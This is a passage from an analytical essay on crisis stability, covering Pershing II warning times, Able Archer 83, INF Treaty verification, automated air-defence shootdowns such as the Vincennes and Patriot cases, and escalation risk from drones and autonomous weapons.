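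Flight times are also in dispute. Participants in the Moscow conference cited five to six minutes, while the Board reported that Soviet planners expected about eight minutes of warning for Moscow. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the earth, the most efficient ballistic flight lasts roughly the square root of twice the distance divided by the acceleration of gravity. For 2,000 km this gives nearly 11 minutes, and a flight of five and a half minutes would cover little more than 500 km. The eight-minute figure is therefore plausible as the time left once radar had detected the missile. The lower figure, which still circulates, is hard to reconcile with a normal flight to Moscow.

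The missile's true range mattered less for crisis stability than the range Soviet planners believed it had. The American government could not easily have reassured them, because it would have had to prove that the missile could not do something its maker had once advertised. A cautious planner might also have assumed that a lighter warhead or an improved motor would make up a shortfall of only 200 km.

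### Launch on warning and the fear of losing the leaders

The Pershing II force, with 108 warheads, could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, whose missile silos alone held about 4,500 weapons ready to fire within minutes. Soviet leaders instead feared decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off before they can order retaliation. Missiles from the United States, arriving some twenty minutes later, might then hit the silos before the Soviet missiles had been launched.

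The Soviet system was exposed to such an attack. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, probably no more than three political leaders could authorise nuclear weapons, and crews could not fire without codes that only the leadership could release. The Board estimated that leaders would usually have at most ten minutes to confer, agree and issue orders, possibly while hurrying to a bunker. In exercises, some silo crews launched within three minutes of receiving an order. These steps add up to about thirteen minutes, which compares with the available warning as follows:

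| Attack on Moscow | Soviet warning, by the Board's estimates |
| --- | --- |
| Missiles from the United States | About 30 minutes |
| Missiles from submarines | A little over 15 minutes |
| Pershing II, by Soviet calculations | About 8 minutes |

Before the early 1980s, Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States and 5 to 15 minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines. New radars and satellites then lengthened both times. Soviet leaders had already lived with very short warning of submarine missiles, but those missiles were less accurate. The Pershing II combined short warning with the ability to destroy the bunkers where the leaders would shelter.

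A government in this position can adopt launch on warning, firing its own missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. This protects the missiles, but a false alarm could then start a war. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported missiles on their way from the United States. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, and his superiors accepted his decision. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, puts the system's warning time at 25 minutes at most. With eight minutes, Petrov's superiors would have had much less time to question the report.

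Leaders can also save time by delegating authority to officers who will survive an attack. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, published articles questioning whether the country's ailing leaders could respond quickly enough, which the Board read as a veiled argument for delegation. The Soviet Union later adopted a limited form of delegation with Perimeter, a system on duty from 1985. It would let officers in a deep bunker order retaliation if leaders had activated it beforehand, sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the General Staff was lost. Perimeter could reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because retaliation no longer depended on the leaders surviving. It also moved the leaders' decision earlier, before anyone knew what had happened.

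Soviet forces also became ready to fire sooner. Missile submarines on duty needed four hours' notice before 1980 and 20 minutes by the middle of the decade, and in January 1983 the armed forces added a special alert condition for a surprise attack already under way. The Pershing II was only one cause. Several of these changes began before it arrived, when Soviet planners were also worried about new American intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles.

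Short warning times barely changed how certain of an attack a rational Soviet leader would need to be before striking first. Even if Soviet forces had destroyed every Pershing II, American submarines could still have devastated the Soviet Union. Striking first would have been nearly as disastrous as being struck, so a leader would have needed to be almost certain. The danger was that, with less time to detect a false alarm, officials could become certain of an attack that was not coming.

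### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, just before the first Pershing IIs arrived, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, which rehearsed how the alliance would authorise the use of nuclear weapons after a Soviet invasion. Some writers describe it as the closest the world came to nuclear war after 1962, while others think Soviet leaders barely noticed it.

Tension was already high. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Since 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, had been running RYaN, a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Its officers abroad had to report every two weeks even when they had found nothing. Some officers in London thought Moscow was wrong about American intentions but sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow wanted them. Schelling's cautious government accepts weaker evidence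 as it grows more afraid, and in this case Moscow's fear also produced some of the evidence.

According to the Board, the exercise had new features: NATO tested new release procedures, sent messages that took its forces through each stage of alert on paper, and had some aircraft taxi out with realistic dummy warheads. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, add that a related exercise had just flown 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

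Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland responded by stopping routine flying, moving nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and keeping some aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness. Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw part of this and advised his commander not to raise the American alert. A report that one Soviet air army had prepared for immediate use of nuclear weapons reached his service only in December. In 1989 he wrote that, had he known this at the time, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given." State Department historians later printed his account in an *Editorial Note*.

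His complaint prompted the Board's review. The Board concluded that Soviet forces were genuinely worried and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". It also admitted that it was hard to judge how worried they were and that American intelligence had found no large-scale preparations for war. It most firmly criticized the CIA and other agencies for confidently dismissing the alarm as propaganda in 1984. The Board thought analysts should have weighed each explanation by its likelihood and by the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. Even if a Soviet fear of attack was unlikely, the possibility could have justified a quieter exercise.

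Miles argues that there was no war scare. Many accounts of a scare depend on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, and nobody has found the urgent telegram that he remembered. RYaN's central computer model was still a research project, and its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. East German officers knew the script of the Able Archer exercise beforehand, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of war. The Soviet leadership held an emergency meeting over the Korean airliner but spent its first two meetings after Able Archer mostly on domestic business.

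Miles adds that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, when the exercise moved to nuclear weapons and an attack under its cover would have been most likely. The dates are uncertain. The Board thought the halt in routine flying lasted until the 10th and the alert was over by the 11th. Perroots dated the start of the exercise to 3 November, while the Board dated it to the 7th.

Miles makes a strong case that the Soviet leadership never considered a pre-emptive strike. He is less convincing about the air force. He sees its alert as partly a reminder to Washington that Soviet forces were ready, but the Board reported that commanders had ordered many of the steps to be taken in secret, and steps hidden from Washington could not have served as a reminder. Much of his other evidence comes from former officials speaking years later or from the archives of Soviet allies, since the KGB's files remain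 closed. The *Editorial Note* treats the Soviet motive as unclear. The most likely explanation is that air commanders took precautions against an attack they thought improbable, while the political leaders paid little attention.

Able Archer provides little evidence about the Pershing II, since none was yet in Germany. The older Pershings that took part could fly only 740 km. No comparable crisis arose while the new missiles were in place, so the argument that they would have made such a crisis more dangerous is based on flight times, Soviet procedures and what officials said they feared.

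### NATO's case and the 1987 treaty

NATO governments argued that the missiles made war less likely. If the Soviet Union could attack western Europe with SS-20s and expect its own territory to be spared, it might be tempted to try. American missiles in Europe removed that expectation. The CIA listed among Moscow's worries that "the USSR's sanctuary will be gone", which was almost exactly the deployment's purpose. The threat to Soviet territory therefore both frightened Soviet planners and deterred them, and no change of wording or basing would have removed the fear without weakening the deterrent. However, NATO could have achieved much of the same deterrence with cruise missiles alone, which would have left the Soviet Union more warning time.

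Supporters also credit the deployment with producing the INF Treaty. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and older medium-range missiles, and Moscow refused. Six years later Gorbachev accepted a broader version of that bargain, which covered all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. By June 1991 the two governments had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

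Other accounts, including one in E-International Relations, stress the European peace movements and the change of leadership in Moscow. The timing supports part of each view. The Soviet Union kept adding SS-20s between 1979 and 1983 despite NATO's promise to deploy, and it first responded to the missiles' arrival by walking out of negotiations, so deployment alone was clearly not enough. But without the Pershing IIs, the United States would have had little to offer in exchange for missiles that Moscow had already paid for. Gorbachev probably needed both a reason to want a settlement and something to gain from it.

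### Why the missiles could be counted

The treaty's inspections were more intrusive than any the two powers had accepted before. Each side declared the number and location of its missiles and launchers, and inspectors from the other side visited to check the figures. They watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. They could also inspect sites at short notice for thirteen years, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end.

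Verification was harder at the Soviet factory at Votkinsk. The factory still made an intercontinental missile, which the INF Treaty allowed, but the missile's first stage looked much like the SS-20's. American inspectors therefore stayed beside the factory gate, where they could measure large shipments and X-ray some of them. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Utah.

These methods worked because the missiles were large, came from few factories and needed special launchers. Their range depended mainly on the size of their motors, which an inspector could measure. A total ban was also easier to check than a limit would have been, since a single missile found after the deadline proved a violation. The treaty did not try to verify everything, and it let both sides remove and keep the nuclear warheads and guidance equipment before destroying the missiles.

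Cruise missiles were the treaty's weak point, because their range depends partly on how much fuel they carry. The United States accused Russia of testing one, the 9M729, beyond the limit. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed its launch canister and gave the missile's range as 480 km, which nobody could check by looking at the canister. The United States left the treaty that year and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Russia soon followed.

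The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and Russia argued that this covered American armed drones. The United States replied that a drone that returns to base is not a missile. Even under the American reading, the treaty would have banned both countries from having a truck-launched one-way attack drone with a range of 1,000 km. A future agreement could still limit such drones by their range, size or number of launchers, but measuring and X-raying them would not help to limit their autonomy, which depends on software.

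## Automated air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft, 1988 and 2003

Armed forces automated air defence among the first kinds of combat because crews have so little time to respond to a missile or a fast jet. Some of the best-documented mistakes by people working with automated weapons have happened in air defence. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one. These cases are only indirect evidence on autonomous weapons, because people took part in each decision and none of the shootdowns happened in a crisis between great powers.

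### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

In 1987 the United States began escorting Kuwaiti oil tankers through the Persian Gulf, where Iran and Iraq, then at war, were attacking merchant ships. That May an Iraqi jet hit an American frigate, the USS Stark, by mistake. The Navy then told its captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. It later sent the Vincennes there, partly to counter Iran's shore-based missiles. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and missile-control system that can track many targets at once.

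On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Civil and military aircraft shared the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which combined the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony:

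| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | Altitude on the ship's computers | What the crew did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles | Just airborne | Detected the aircraft and labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 feet | Began radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet | Reported a transponder code used by Iranian F-14s |
| 06:51 | 28 | 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
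| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 feet | Held fire on the captain's decision |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Began telling the captain that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet | Fired two missiles |

The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet and still climbing. All 290 people on board died.

The F-14 report came from an operator who had selected the airliner on his console as it left the runway. His equipment kept interrogating the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. Signals were travelling unusually far that morning, and a military aircraft on the ground probably replied. The ship's main computer recorded only the airliner's code throughout.

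The altitude error is harder to explain, because the correct figure was on the crew's consoles. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. The sailor who reported the descent already believed that he was watching an F-14 attack. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, and later said, "I had no reason to doubt them." Another crew member remembered seeing 7,800 feet, a height the tapes showed the airliner passing through 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

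Senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Fogarty thought the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that an unidentified aircraft flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings would have looked hostile at any altitude.

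Crowe's argument is plausible, but the crew of the USS Sides, another American ship about 18 miles away, saw much the same data. Two of its sailors thought the aircraft was a civilian flight, and its captain judged it no threat, partly because F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. He was under less pressure, since the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

The ship's position gave the crew little time to correct mistakes. Aegis normally gives a crew extra time because its radar has such a long range, but Crowe noted that this advantage shrinks close to an enemy airfield. Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the first detection, and he knew of a possible threat for only three minutes and 40 seconds of that. He spent much of that shorter period dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

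### One minute in Kuwait

The Patriot is an American ground-based air defence system that can run in a semi-automatic or an automatic mode. A psychologist who worked on it from the late 1970s described it for CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, as one of the first American weapons to use what is now called lethal autonomy. MIT Technology Review reported that the United States deployed 40 Patriot batteries for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and set them to run with a high degree of automation, and that its allies deployed another 22.

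Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reconstructed what followed:

1. The Tornado's identification system, which should answer a coded signal from friendly forces, had passed a check before take-off. It then failed, probably through a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
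2. The pilot followed the published route home and began to descend.
3. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its computer classed the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery.
4. The crew sent the coded signal and got no answer.
5. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The missile hit the jet at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

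The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because programmers had based it on types available worldwide rather than on those Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system. The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

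On 2 April 2003, two Patriot batteries mistook an American F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In his last e-mail home, he had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his main concerns (UPI 2003). No minute-by-minute account is public. Investigators found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). The military took more than 20 months to publish the summary, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database.

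Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported a third incident, in which a Patriot battery wrongly tracked an American fighter and the pilot bombed a radar in response. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion, in addition to the two friendly jets. Two of 11 targets is about 18 percent, which fits the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure for the share of Patriot engagements that were against friendly aircraft.

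The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Army had given the Patriot too much autonomy and that operators should have had more say in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board also called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

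Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and stop looking for its errors. The political scientist Michael Horowitz discusses it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, citing an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues. Participants monitored a system either unaided or with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events that it failed to flag and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

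Automation bias fits the Tornado case but not the Vincennes, where the crew would have done better to believe the computer. An order to trust the machine might have saved the airliner, but a similar order contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Horowitz expects militaries to trust a new technology too much at first and then, after accidents, too little. He adds that slightly distrusting a good warning system may help guard against automation bias.

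Practice with real identification problems would probably help crews more than general instructions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

Such misidentifications have continued with newer equipment. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting, after its crew misidentified the jet as an anti-ship missile. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the officer on watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

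### What one alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm is true depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, as well as on the quality of the sensor. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its rival is attacking. Its sensor detects 99 percent of attacks, and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there is no attack. In 10,000 such situations, the sensor would detect 99 of the 100 real attacks and give 99 false alarms in the other 9,900 cases. An alarm would therefore have a 50 percent chance of being true.

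Suppose a second sensor of the same quality checks independently. If it also reports an attack, the chance rises to 99 percent. If it reports nothing, the chance falls back to 1 percent.

In the earlier worked example, moving a powerful but vulnerable force close to a rival lowered the rival's strike threshold from 60 to 40 percent. At the lower threshold, the rival would strike after a single alarm instead of waiting, and half the time it would be striking a country that had not attacked.

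The same example shows the value of having time for a second check. With the lower threshold, the loss is 40 from striking first and 100 from absorbing the first blow. A government that strikes on the first alarm expects to lose 40. If it can check first, half the time the check confirms the attack and it strikes, losing 40. The other half of the time it waits, and the remaining 1 percent risk of attack gives an average loss of 1. Its expected loss falls to 20.5, and the chance that it starts a war by mistake falls from 50 percent to 0.5 percent. The check would be worth making even if the delay added 39 to the loss from a real attack.

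The starting probability makes a large difference:

| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |

A government in a crisis considers an attack more likely, so it may act on an alarm that it would have questioned a month earlier. American intelligence had warned the crew of the USS Vincennes of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday, which would have made a report of an approaching F-14 easier to believe.

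Nobody knows for certain how likely a crew should have thought it, before weighing other evidence, that an aircraft was military. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, so a crew might reasonably have expected a challenged aircraft to be military. But at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the region in a single week that July.

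In Iraq, the initial estimate of the chance that an aircraft was hostile should have been very low. The physicist Theodore Postol pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the Iraqi air force was not flying, so the Patriots had no reason to fire at any aircraft. A rule against firing at aircraft would not have been enough to save the Tornado, because the Patriot crew saw a missile on their screen. Limiting the definition of a hostile missile to the types Iraq was known to have might have saved it.

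The second check also has to be independent. Three other crew members on the Vincennes supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that view separately. In the Tornado case, the computer classified targets as missiles partly because they lacked an identification signal, so the missing signal could not also confirm the classification.

### The "flash war" argument

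In these cases only one side was using an automated defence. Several writers argue that the danger grows when both sides do, because either side's software may mistake the other's defensive reaction for an attack. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), imagining two hostile swarms operating close together, each programmed to react within a split second. Software that mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame could start a battle before any person understood what had happened.

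In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compared this danger with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to falling prices and to one another, then recovered most of the loss about as quickly. An automatic five-second pause in trading on a major futures market helped stop the fall. Scharre argued that in war there is no equivalent authority that can halt both sides.

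*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) explained why testing cannot remove the risk. An enemy can easily exploit a perfectly predictable weapon, so designers will leave their weapons some freedom in how they behave. Each side also keeps its software secret and replaces it often, so lessons from an encounter between two older systems may not apply to newer ones. A commander may therefore not know when his own weapons would fire first.

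Such an exchange would run out of control if each shot provoked, on average, more than one in return. If each shot provokes half a shot, the exchange dies out after about two shots in total, however fast the weapons are. If each provokes one and a half, the tenth round of replies contains about 58 shots and, at two seconds a round, is reached in 20 seconds. The software's rules for returning fire therefore determine whether the exchange grows, and if it does, its speed determines whether anyone can stop it. Limiting how many shots a weapon may fire without fresh approval could serve part of the purpose of the pause in trading, but a government would be reluctant to accept such a limit if it feared a mass attack.

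Nobody has seen a flash war. The closest case in the 2003 record came when an American pilot bombed a radar after a Patriot wrongly tracked his jet, and the exchange ended there. In a RAND wargame, however, machine speed contributed to inadvertent escalation.

### Whether leaders would still have time

One reply is that a fast engagement need not lead to a fast war, because weapons run out of ammunition or targets, and governments can then take hours or days to decide what to do next. Iran did not openly retaliate for Flight 655, and within three weeks it accepted a United Nations plan to end its war with Iraq. In January 2020 an Iranian crew, on alert for an American attack, shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, and that did not start a war either. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines both cases, along with the Patriot shootdowns, to understand how people work with automated air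 defences.

These examples offer limited reassurance because Iran was much weaker than the United States, and the airliner shot down in 2020 belonged to neither adversary. They are less reassuring still if software may attack the bases or command centres behind an approaching force, rather than only defend its own unit. Leaders could then lose much of what they would need to keep fighting before they learned of the battle. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz argued that fear of losing that quickly could tempt a state to strike first.

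Leaders also need accurate information to use their time well. Nearly eight hours after the missiles hit Flight 655, the American command in the Gulf was still reporting a probable F-14, though it knew that an airliner was overdue at Dubai. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that Crowe's first public account gave the wrong speed, altitude and route for the aircraft and wrongly described it as diving.

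Leys suggests that autonomy could offer a way out of a crisis because a government could blame a malfunction. That would work only if its rival believed the excuse. The Vincennes's tapes established the facts, but Navy analysts sent their first results only five days after the shootdown. If both machines in a clash were destroyed, there might be no record to examine.

A clear warning may not prevent the first shot. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, describes a naval blockade by autonomous weapons that attack anything crossing a set line, and judges it most stable when the weapons work as intended and the rival knows they do. In 1987 the United States had published a notice telling pilots in the Gulf to answer its warships' calls, but the crew of Flight 655 were busy with the climb and probably not listening to the emergency frequency. Several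 warnings also went out on a military channel and were addressed to an Iranian fighter.

### Better sensors and the 2026 debate on warning

Another reply, from Horowitz, is that software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think before responding. The Vincennes case partly supports this. Rogers learned of the threat more than three minutes after the radar first detected the aircraft, and better software might have saved much of that time or displayed the altitude where he could see it. But it could not have given him more than the seven minutes between detection and firing, because the aircraft had only just taken off. The same limit applies to any force close to a rival's bases, as it did to the Pershing II, which left Moscow about eight minutes.

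Horowitz also notes that developers would have to train nuclear warning software on simulated attacks, because there is no collection of real ones. They might therefore not know its true detection and false-alarm rates, on which the 50 percent figure depends.

In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua questions whether earlier warning gives leaders useful time. AI can spot unusual military activity in seconds, but judging whether it is an exercise, a threat or the start of an attack takes much longer. Governments usually need less confidence to take precautions than to reach that judgement, so they may raise readiness or move forces while still unsure. The rival may see those steps as preparations for war.

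The table of alarms shows how this could happen. A government with a 60 percent threshold would not strike on a single alarm, which implies a 50 percent chance of attack, but it would very likely put its forces on alert. If the rival saw this and raised its own estimate of an attack from 1 to 10 percent, a single false alarm on its side would then raise that estimate to 92 percent, above either threshold.

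Phua suggests that leaders ask four questions before acting on a warning from an AI system: whether others can see the response, whether the leaders can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their later options. Moving aircrews closer to their jets would raise fewer concerns on these questions than launching drones towards the rival's coast. The questions are harder to apply to autonomous weapons already stationed nearby, because switching them to a more automatic mode is invisible and easy to reverse until one fires.

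## Drones shot down, seized or astray between rival states, 2016 to 2025

The airliner and the two jets had people aboard, but rival states now also lose vehicles with nobody inside, and so far no two of them have gone to war over one. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that this is more than luck. He argues that leaders use drones more readily because they put fewer people at risk, but that drone operations are less likely than similar crewed ones to grow into a wider conflict. If he is right, stationing uncrewed weapons near a rival could make each incident less likely to escalate but also lead to more incidents, and so more chances for something to go wrong.

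### The incidents

A 2001 collision between crewed aircraft is a useful comparison. On 1 April, a Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan, and the fighter's pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" about the pilot and about landing without permission. While China held the crew, neither government could easily drop the matter.

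In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship sent out a small boat and seized an underwater glider that an American survey ship, USNS Bowditch, was recovering about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. The 60 kg glider measured temperature and salinity. Cronk (2016), in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, relayed the Pentagon's account that the Chinese crew ignored radio calls to return it and that the whole incident took place within 500 yards. According to Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016), the Chinese defence ministry said its sailors had examined an unidentified device to protect passing ships. This explanation is hard to believe, because the glider was marked and was beside the ship collecting it.

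Donald Trump, then president-elect, said China could keep the glider. China returned it after five days. Blanchard (2016), in *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure*, reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman praised the two militaries' "quite smooth communication channels" but also blamed American surveillance near China for the incident.

The most dangerous of these cases came on 20 June 2019, when an Iranian missile destroyed an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a US Navy surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. U.S. Central Command (2019) said it was in international airspace over the Strait of Hormuz, while Iran said it had entered Iranian territory. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile sites, then called them off at a late stage because he thought the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States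 responded with a cyberattack. The Iran Primer quotes Trump as saying that a crew on board "would have made a big, big difference." An Iranian general said his forces could also have fired at a crewed American patrol plane but chose not to.

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. The fighters dumped fuel on it and one hit its propeller, and its operators then brought it down in the water. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control in a sharp manoeuvre. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. Whether or not existing rules for such encounters covered drones, neither government took the matter much further. The Pentagon soon published video transmitted by the drone, which showed a fighter closing in and a bent propeller blade and provided evidence that did not depend on recovering the wreck.

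In the fifth incident, the drones may have strayed or may have been sent as a test. During a Russian attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot down a few of them. Russia said it had not planned to strike targets in Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. Trump said the incursion might have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, rejected that. Poland asked to consult its NATO allies, which sent more aircraft to NATO's eastern border.

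A single jammer could have misled all twenty drones, so their number is weaker evidence of a deliberate incursion than it seems. Their route, their fuel load and what they did inside Poland are better evidence, but a government needs time to collect it.

These incidents are consistent with Lin-Greenberg's argument but do not prove it, because crewed incidents between great powers usually end peacefully too. According to his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), Soviet and Chinese forces shot down dozens of American military aircraft outside combat zones during the Cold War. The United States mostly responded to the loss of a crewed plane with strongly worded diplomatic messages. When it lost a drone, it generally refused to admit the loss, even after the rival had paraded the wreckage through its own capital.

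His best real-world comparison comes from the Turkish-Syrian border. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. In November Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a Russian pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, deployed air-defence ships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. The two shootdowns involved the same countries and the same border, only weeks apart. But the jet was also Russia's second loss, and Russia may have seen a pattern that it wanted to stop.

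### Seven teams and one shootdown

An experiment can remove such complications by changing only one thing. Lin-Greenberg ran one with 28 people with military experience, whom he randomly assigned to seven teams of three to five (*Wargame of Drones*, 2022). He held the games at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017 (*Game of Drones*, 2019). Half the participants had worked in air defence or with drones.

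Every team played the planning staff of an American air operations centre. The scenario was set in Dakastan, an invented American ally in Central Asia whose hostile neighbour, Katunia, claimed part of its territory. A Katunian missile had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small plane whose crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander. Note-takers recorded the discussions and interviewed the teams afterwards.

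| What the teams planned or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Sending forces to the crash site | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| A need to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Fear that retaliation would escalate too far | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Every team that lost a drone responded. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn Katunia. Another issued a formal protest, raised the alert level of American forces and sent a further reconnaissance flight. A third ordered a show of force near the disputed region. The fourth wanted a United Nations condemnation, threatened sanctions, and planned to escort future drones with fighters and to use force if Katunia fired again. The escorts would have put pilots back within range of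 the type of missile that had just destroyed a drone, so the next shootdown could have been of a crewed aircraft, which had led other teams to order strikes.

Lin-Greenberg sorts the players' reasons for hitting back into practical and emotional ones. The practical reason is to prevent further losses, by destroying what the enemy used or by showing that attacks have consequences. The emotional reason is anger, which makes people more willing to take risks to punish whoever caused it. Players who had lost a drone joked about it. An Army officer asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" and his team later agreed that it was not going to war over a Predator. Players who had lost a crew spoke very differently, with an Army colonel saying, "The gloves are off."

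Players did not have to be angry to order a strike. One of the three teams that had lost a crew argued calmly about what would change Katunia's behaviour. An Air Force cyber officer wanted to move forces into position first and shoot only if that failed, while an Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile launchers. The team settled on a single missile site, which an American aircraft would attack from Dakastani airspace to avoid further risk. Across the seven games, practical reasons also came up more often than emotional ones. This matters for larger losses because a government may need to replace hundreds of lost drones, or protect those it has left, without being angry about any of them.

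He also surveyed 158 American military officers, using a similar story. Some read about a drone and others about a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. They chose a response on a five-point scale: no action, a formal protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, officers chose milder responses for the drone. The difference remained even when the pilot was rescued, so deaths cannot explain all of it. Officers seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself.

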